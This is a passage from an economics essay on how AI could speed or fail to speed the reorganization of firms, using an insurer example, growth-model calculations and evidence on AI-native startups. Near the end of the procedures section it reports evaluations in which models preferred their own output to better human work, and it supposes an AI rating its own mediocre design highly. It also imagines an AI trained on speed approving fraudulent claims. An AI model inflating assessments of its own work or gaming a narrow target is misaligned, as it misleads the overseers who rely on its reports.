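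A firm can learn some of what it needs to know only by waiting. Suppose customers have six months to appeal against a rejected claim. The insurer can't know how many rejections under a new procedure will survive appeal until those months are over, and more AI agents won't make customers appeal sooner. Calendar time is a fourth input to building the stock, after human work, AI labour and money, and nobody can increase its supply.

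Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, call the resulting problem "time compression diseconomies" and attribute it to the same diminishing returns that cause adjustment costs. In their example, a business student may learn less in a one-year course than in a two-year one, even if every input except time is doubled. They also cite evidence that crash research programmes achieve less than slower ones with the same total budget. Trust is a more extreme case because a firm earns it through a record of honest dealing, which takes time to build. The insurer's supervisors may similarly refuse to let AI approve claims until they have seen a year of its decisions.

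The simplest way to add calendar time is to make building work count only after a trial period. With a two-year trial, the law of motion is

B(next year) = 0.9 × B + 0.15 × (M two years ago)

If AI does all the building and M was 1 before the start, output after ten years is 68 instead of 246, because the stock entering service reflects the much smaller AI workforce of two years earlier. Output still ends up doubling every year, but it runs about two years further behind.

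Better AI can reduce the number of trials the insurer needs, even if each trial takes just as long. If the insurer needs four six-month rounds to get a procedure right, it waits two years. An AI system that designs better trials, or tests many versions side by side, might need only two rounds and finish in one year. It could also replace some trials with simulations based on old claims, as long as customers respond to the new procedure much as they did to the old one.

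Calendar time holds back output more if each round can improve the existing organization by only a certain percentage. Suppose B can't grow by more than 30% a year, however much AI works on it. Output after ten years is then about 20, and its growth falls to 30% a year. Time now acts like an essential human input whose supply grows slowly. Which version applies depends on whether a larger AI workforce learns more from each trial. If it does, the trial period only delays output. Otherwise, the speed of trials limits growth.

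Much of the delay that modellers attribute to calendar time may be due to poor management, which AI could reduce. In *Time compression (dis)economies*, Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018) studied 459 oil and gas investments from 1997 to 2010. They estimate that firms could have completed about 88% of the projects faster and at lower cost, with an average saving of $6.3 million from finishing one month earlier. The other 12% showed time compression diseconomies, meaning that finishing faster would have cost more.

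Still, the study measures the cost of going somewhat faster than firms actually did. Even if a project would be cheaper to finish in 35 months than in 36, finishing it in six may be impossible. An oil platform also has a design before construction begins, whereas the insurer is working out part of its design as it goes, so the insurer's progress probably depends more on feedback.

### Intangibles that produce more intangibles

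Complementary capital can help build more of itself even without advanced AI. Once the insurer has merged its databases, its staff can use them to find the next procedure worth changing. Dierickx and Cool observe that firms with a lot of know-how often find it easier to add more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues already allow for this in their growth accounting, and in their 2018 draft they consider how it affects measured productivity.

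If the insurer uses its merged data to design a fraud check, the unrecorded input (the data) and the unrecorded output (the check) partly cancel. If it also moves twenty clerks from claims to the design work, measured productivity falls. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the J-curve becomes more pronounced when production of intangibles accelerates and uses growing amounts of recorded capital and labour. Rented AI would have the same effect, because the access fee is a recorded cost even when the AI is used for reorganization.

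One version of their formula separates the two omissions:

measured − true TFP growth = (hidden stock's income × its growth) − (hidden investment × its growth)

The formula's income and investment terms can be far from cancelling when the economy spends 15% of output on building B. Suppose that statisticians weight AI by what firms pay for it and that other recorded inputs stay constant. In the long run, B earns nearly all income, and recorded output is the 85% of output that isn't spent on building B. The hidden stock's income is then 118% of recorded output, and hidden investment is 18%. The hidden stock and hidden investment both grow by 20% a year, so the income term is 23.5 percentage points and the investment term is 3.5.

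Official TFP growth would be 20% a year, although true TFP in the model doesn't grow. The errors cancelled in the earlier steady state because recorded capital grew as fast as the hidden stock. Here recorded capital doesn't grow, so statisticians attribute B's contribution to TFP. Equal weights exaggerate the error, but it would have the same sign with a smaller weight on B, as long as B earned more than firms were investing in it.

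Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a more extreme possibility in a footnote, that productivity statistics start to lose their value if firms shift towards using intangible assets to make intangible output. An economy in which AI mainly improves organizations would be moving in that direction, because much of the AI's work would go into assets that no statistical office counts.

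## Whether AI systems can do the work of reorganizing firms

In the simulation, output after ten years ranged from 2.65 to 246 depending on who builds complementary capital, so a forecaster needs to know how much of that capital AI can build. A firm that reorganizes has to write software, clean its data, learn how its procedures work and redesign them, train its staff, and change who may make which decisions. AI is already good at writing software, but it can do much less about authority and trust.

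### The case that the delay disappears

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls slow diffusion "cope", an excuse for models that can't yet do the work. Patel argues that an AI worker as capable as a person could read all of a firm's messages and documents in minutes and pick up the skills of the firm's other AI workers. The firm would also avoid the risk of a bad hire, because every copy of a tested model is the same. Since companies hire people all the time, Patel reasons, they should find it even easier to take on AI.

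Patel borrows a comparison from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expects human-level AI to find work as skilled and enterprising immigrants do, without anyone redesigning the economy for it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes contrasts three views of how AI will enter a new field such as industrial design. Economists tend to think people must develop the AI for the task and integrate it. Researchers who expect today's language models to reach human level think AI will eventually do the developing and integrating. Byrnes thinks nobody will have to do either, because a sufficiently general AI will work out the job for itself, as people do.

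In the model, people are essential to building B under the economists' view, while AI labour can do all the building under the researchers' view. Under Byrnes's view, B is not in the production function, and AI workers add to human ones. With the standard exponent of 0.65 on labour, a hundredfold increase in labour then raises output 20-fold, even if buildings and machines stay the same. If B is instead fixed at 1 and the elasticity is 0.5, the same increase in AI labour slightly less than doubles output.

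The immigrant comparison works because firms already have complementary capital for human workers. A new clerk at the insurer gets a manual, a caseload and a supervisor, and an AI that could do everything a clerk does could use them too. But a procedure that works with one extra clerk may fail with a hundred. If the insurer adds AI clerks and keeps its one overworked supervisor, claims will wait even longer. It could also replace the supervisor with AI, but then it has to decide who is responsible for wrong decisions, which it doesn't have to do when it promotes an immigrant.

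Patel and Byrnes both think their argument applies to a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. Patel describes a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel answers that every job contains hundreds of such small tasks, each specific to one workplace, and that training a model separately for each isn't worthwhile. In December 2025 Patel saw no robust and efficient way for AI to pick up such skills, and thought it might take another 5 to 10 years for AI to learn on the job as well as people do. Byrnes doubts that language models will ever run large projects alone, and expects a different kind of AI to do so, probably in 5 to 25 years.

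Patel cites AI companies' low revenue as evidence that the models fall short. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and AI companies earned a tiny fraction of that in 2025. But a shortage of complementary capital would also keep revenue low, because AI's share of income falls when AI labour outgrows B. New firms offer a better test because they have no old procedures to get in the way.

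### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Reading every document in minutes helps only if the documents describe how the firm works. The management professor Ethan Mollick doubts that they do in *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can*, an essay published in his newsletter One Useful Thing a few months before Patel's. He describes a study by Ruthanne Huising of teams that mapped what their own company did, from raw materials to finished goods. The chief executive put his head on the table when a manager walked him through the map, which showed processes whose output nobody used, semi-official ways of getting things done and a lot of duplicated work.

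Suppose an insurer's clerks always phone one garage before approving its repairs, because of an old dispute that no document mentions. An AI that has only read the manual won't make the call. It could learn about the habit by asking, as a new clerk would, and it could interview 400 clerks in an afternoon. AI can therefore acquire much of this unwritten knowledge, though it takes longer than a few minutes. A harder problem is that clerks who expect to lose their jobs have a good reason to withhold what they know.

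Mollick also suggests that a firm might get around the problem by defining a good result and training AI to produce it, without ever mapping its procedures. This would apply the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 observation that AI systems based on human expertise tend to lose to general methods with more computing power. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess by playing against itself and needed none of the strategy that programmers had written into earlier systems.

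Mollick gave the same charting task to two AI agents. Manus relies on long hand-written instructions, whereas OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent on the quality of finished work. ChatGPT agent produced a working spreadsheet, while the one from Manus had errors. This is weak evidence because it covers only one task, and Mollick leaves open which approach will work better in real organizations. Insight Partners' *The jagged frontier of generative AI* (2026), which summarizes a later conversation with Mollick, lists as a takeaway that the bitter lesson is now arriving in business.

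Training an AI on results requires a clear measure of success, preferably one that is available quickly. In chess, the result is clear as soon as the game ends. The insurer wants fast payments, little fraud and few complaints, and these goals conflict. An AI trained on speed alone, for example, would approve every claim, including fraudulent ones. The insurer also learns of some wrongful rejections only on appeal.

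### Software and data

AI already writes most of the code at some software companies. The AI developer Anthropic reported in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Engineers there increasingly direct and review the work. Code contributed per engineer per day was over 45 times its 2024 level.

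Leading a project is harder than writing its code. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, and people supervised the work. The share of work Claude leads is a better guide to reorganization than the share of code it writes, because an insurer, for example, has to decide what a new system should do before anyone writes it. The speed of the increase, from under 1% in February, matters as much as the level.

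An ordinary insurer is unlikely to match Anthropic's results soon, because Anthropic has unusual access to its own models and its staff know them well. Demirer and colleagues found that releases rose far less than the amount of code, and He and colleagues found little measurable gain in older code.

Data cleaning suits AI because much of the work is reading. Microsoft, which sells AI, describes a startup that uses AI to find useful information in city council transcripts and planning documents (*What can AI-native startups teach the rest of us?*). The insurer's AI could similarly read old claim letters to work out which customer numbers in its three databases belong to the same person. But if it matches two million customers with 99.5% accuracy, 10,000 people will have the wrong records, and someone will have to find those errors.

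The work also gets harder as firms grow. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that the cost of continually rewriting internal systems grows faster than the firm does, because large firms have more old systems and more links between them. The insurer's three databases have three possible links, while a company with 30 databases has 435. If AI makes each link cheap to rebuild, large firms should gain the most, though they would also have the most links to test.

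### Procedures

Most firms don't yet ask AI to redesign how they work. According to *AI-Native Product Management* (2026), companies that use AI to manage their products mostly use it for single tasks and leave the surrounding process largely unchanged. The paper proposes that AI should instead watch customers and competitors continuously, challenge product plans, and reopen them when important assumptions change. The benefits it lists are still only expected.

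*Do AI-Native Biotechs Need Departments?* (2026) tests different forms of organization, though with AI agents instead of a real firm's staff. In one, agents imitate the departments of a drug company, and each writes a memo for a committee. In another, all agents work from a single shared forecast of a drug's prospects and choose the next step from it. The shared forecast did better when the goal was deals, approvals and revenue, but had no robust advantage when the judging was neutral. Such tests make designs easy to compare, which should help firms find out what to change. But managers would still have to choose the goal, because the best design depended on it.

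Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) gives a reason to doubt AI's judgement of its own designs. Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, however, models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts, and preferred their own output to better human work. An AI that did the same could design a mediocre claims procedure for the insurer and then rate it highly.

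These results are compatible with Anthropic's. A model can write most of a company's code even if it falls short of the staff, as long as people check its work and send it back for correction. An AI redesign is also useful if it improves on a firm's existing procedure, even if the best consultant would do better. That isn't hard when the existing procedure leaves a finished file waiting four days for a signature.

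### Training

AI can reduce the need for training by taking over tasks, since the insurer doesn't have to retrain clerks for work that people no longer do. It can also coach the people who remain, but there is little evidence on how well this works. Otis and colleagues' AI mentor for Kenyan business owners had no detectable effect on average. But according to an automated summary of a talk by Rembrand Koning (Video Summaries, *AI-Native Companies Will Outperform Everyone Else*), the advice helped entrepreneurs who were already successful. If the same is true inside firms, AI coaching will add the most complementary capital where there is already plenty of it.

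AI workers may need little training once one of them has learned the job, because the others can copy what it knows. Patel expects diminishing returns, with the first thousand AI consultants learning a lot from their work and the next thousand less. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* is more optimistic, arguing that AI might need a thousand times as much experience as a person and still learn faster, because tens of thousands of copies can gather experience at once. The commenter excludes skills such as winning a war, which nobody can practise a thousand times in parallel.

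Copies of an AI system can practise handling claims in parallel, since an insurer receives thousands of claims. They have far fewer chances to practise reorganizing the claims department, because an insurer does that only once every few years. Copies at a thousand insurers could learn from one another's reorganizations, but competing insurers have little reason to allow it.

### Authority, incentives and trust

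AI can draft new decision rights in seconds, but the insurer's managers have to adopt them, and its supervisors lose power if they do. *Advances in Agentic AI* (2025) lists permissions, responsibilities, regulation, technical standards and internal politics among what must fit together before AI works well in an existing company. It concludes that a firm must transform itself before it can take on AI products in any meaningful way, and that the usual arrangements are bound to fail. This conclusion is too strong, because the software firm that He and colleagues studied gave AI much of its code reviewing within months, although its managers wanted the change and its staff already used AI.

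Trust grows slowly when people can't tell where a system will go wrong. Another commenter on Patel's essay observes that people learning calculus make familiar mistakes that a teacher can warn them about, whereas the same AI makes different mistakes at different times. A supervisor who has worked with a clerk for ten years knows which of the clerk's files to check, but doesn't know where to check the work of a model introduced last month.

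AI can help firms gather evidence that its decisions can be trusted. The insurer could have its model decide every claim alongside the supervisors for six months and then compare the results, though more AI wouldn't shorten the six months. A firm can also dismiss its supervisors instead of persuading them, but its directors, regulators and customers would still have to accept decisions that no person has made.

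### How much of the delay is left

A rough calculation shows how uneven progress on the four parts affects the total cost and time. The costs without AI come from the insurer's original reorganization, and the other figures are invented. The calculation assumes that AI cuts the cost and time of software, data work and procedures by 80% and of training by half, but doesn't affect the change in decision rights. It also assumes that the insurer does the parts one after another.

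| Part of the work | Cost without AI | Cost with AI | Months without AI | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and data | $7.0m | $1.4m | 12 | 2.4 |
| Procedures | $1.5m | $0.3m | 3 | 0.6 |
| Training | $2.5m | $1.25m | 3 | 1.5 |
| Decision rights | $1.0m | $1.0m | 6 | 6 |
| Total | $12.0m | $3.95m | 24 | 10.5 |

The cost falls by two-thirds and the time by a little over half. Decision rights accounted for only 8% of the original cost but take up 57% of the time that remains. An estimate based on spending alone would therefore overstate how much AI speeds up the work.

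Six months is a short delay for one reorganization, but it matters more if firms have to reorganize repeatedly to keep up with AI. Suppose each round raises B by 10%. At 24 months a round, B grows by about 5% a year, and at 10.5 months by about 11.5%. If AI did everything instantly except the change in decision rights, which takes six months, B would grow by only 21% a year. Growth could be faster if better AI made each round more valuable, or if managers gave AI wide authority once and didn't have to revisit that decision.

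Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, come closest to testing whether AI already adds to the stock of intangible capital. They measure a firm's AI investment by how many people it employs in jobs that need AI skills. They use workers' job descriptions to measure organization capital, which they define as lasting, firm-specific knowledge that comes from doing the work. AI investment is associated with productivity growth in recent years but not over the previous decade. The gains come from the AI-skilled jobs that build organization capital.

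Babina and colleagues' results support the view that AI speeds up the building of B. But the study counts people with AI skills, so it fits the case in which AI helps and people stay essential, and it can't show what AI would build alone. The association they found could also arise if firms that are already improving hire more AI specialists.

### Firms that start with AI

A new firm has no old organization to convert. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compares startups built around AI with other startups of the same industry and age. The data cover firms that joined the startup programme Y Combinator between 2020 and 2024 and US venture-backed firms that closed their first financing in those years. The AI-native firms are 25% smaller and have half a level less hierarchy. Engineers make up a 13% greater share of their staff, and managers and entry-level workers each make up a roughly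 15% smaller share. Investors still value these firms about as highly as the others.

Antoine Buteau's *The rise of the AI-native firm* reports that 990 of the 2,891 Y Combinator firms had labelled themselves AI startups, and that the staffing records date from January 2025. According to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, the AI startups in this group had about 13 workers on average and the other firms 42, but most of this gap disappears once the comparison allows for industry and age. The difference in size lasts for at least three years after firms leave the programme. In the broader venture-backed sample, the adjusted gap is only 12%.

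Giving staff AI tools doesn't seem to explain why AI-native firms have smaller teams. These firms name tools such as GitHub Copilot in job advertisements 2.6 times as often as other startups, but firms that name them aren't smaller once Kim and Koning control for other differences. Firms that build AI into what they sell have about ten fewer staff than comparable firms. At Fazeshift, for instance, ten people run a service that handles other companies' invoicing and debt collection. Its procedure for chasing late payments was software from the start, so Fazeshift never had to convert employees' know-how into software.

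Comparing these firms with their rivals tests whether old procedures were the main thing holding AI back, which AI companies' revenue couldn't show. If they were, firms without old procedures should have needed far fewer people. They had a quarter fewer, a modest difference that supports Patel's view that the models of that time were themselves the limit. In service industries such as healthcare and media, though, AI-native firms had only about 30% of their peers' staff, so how a firm organized its work mattered much more there. The comparison probably understates the advantage over established companies, because the other startups were also young and able to use AI. The models have also improved a great deal since January 2025.

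The valuations are weaker evidence than the staffing. If two firms have the same value and one has 25% fewer people, its value per employee is 33% higher. In the broader sample, the AI firms' value per employee is 76% higher, although they have only 12% fewer people. This implies that investors value the whole firm about 55% more highly, so most of the advantage per employee comes from the higher valuation and not from the smaller team. Investors were excited about AI in those years, and a high valuation doesn't show that a firm produces more. Kim and Koning caution that their findings are correlations.

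### How fast new firms could take over

Competition could make it unnecessary to convert old firms. A reply in the discussion under *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* argues that if bureaucracy makes one firm inefficient, others will undercut it, unless a patent or market power protects it. AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* makes the related argument that the most aggressive adopters, not the most conservative, will set the speed of adoption.

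Firms that adopt AI aggressively can speed up the reorganization of a market only as fast as business moves to them. Suppose 10% of the insurer's customers reconsider their policy each year. If new AI-based insurers win all of these customers and keep them, they have half the market after 6.6 years. If they win half of them, it takes 13.5 years, about as long as the 14 years in Atkeson and Kehoe's model of a fast-growing economy, where new technology also arrives only in new plants.

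Even so, new firms can raise output a lot. Take an industry in which AI labour is 100, the elasticity is 0.5, and old firms start with a B of 1 that grows by 5% a year. New firms have a B of 4 from the day they open. Each year, a fixed percentage of the staff and AI labour still in old firms moves to new ones.

| Share moving to new firms each year | New firms' share after ten years | Output after ten years |
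|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.2 |
| 5% | 40% | 5.0 |
| 10% | 65% | 6.1 |

At 5% growth, the old firms would need 28 years to reach a B of 4 on their own. But once everyone has moved to the new firms, output stays at 7.7 unless those firms keep improving or still better ones replace them. Entry raises the level of output sooner, but growth after that again depends on how fast firms can build B.

The speed will differ between industries. A customer can try a new presentation tool in an afternoon. A new insurer needs a licence, reserves to pay future claims, and years of claims data to set prices, and a new carmaker needs factories. AI can help with the licence application, but it can't supply the reserves. *The Headless Firm* predicts that AI will favour large firms where knowledge is stable, because lower coordination costs let them exploit their size. Its examples are logistics, manufacturing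 and routine transactions, the last of which makes up much of an insurer's work.

Money and people may also limit entry. According to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*, investors focused on the industries most affected by generative AI make about 8% more investments, but their first funding rounds are about 12% smaller. If all the extra investments are first rounds, total first-round funding falls by about 5%. More startups are opening, but each needs fewer workers, and total startup employment hasn't changed. If AI does much of the work, employment understates what these firms produce, but it doesn't yet show staff leaving old companies in large numbers. AI-native firms also compete for the same scarce people. The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds* describes their hires as mostly senior, from elite universities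 and based in Silicon Valley.

Established firms can copy what works for their rivals. *From the firm- to the application-level* predicts that imitation will hurt small firms most, because the AI applications they can afford are also the easiest to copy. An insurer that sees a new rival settle claims in an hour can buy similar software, but it then has to go through a reorganization that the rival avoided.

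The insurer can also hire the new AI-native firm to handle its claims instead of competing with it. The insurer then closes a department rather than converting it, and the supplier spreads the cost of good procedures over many clients. This spares the insurer the work of rewriting procedures and retraining clerks, which accounted for $4 million of the original $12 million. It still has to clean its data, link its systems to the supplier's and let an outsider approve payments in its name.
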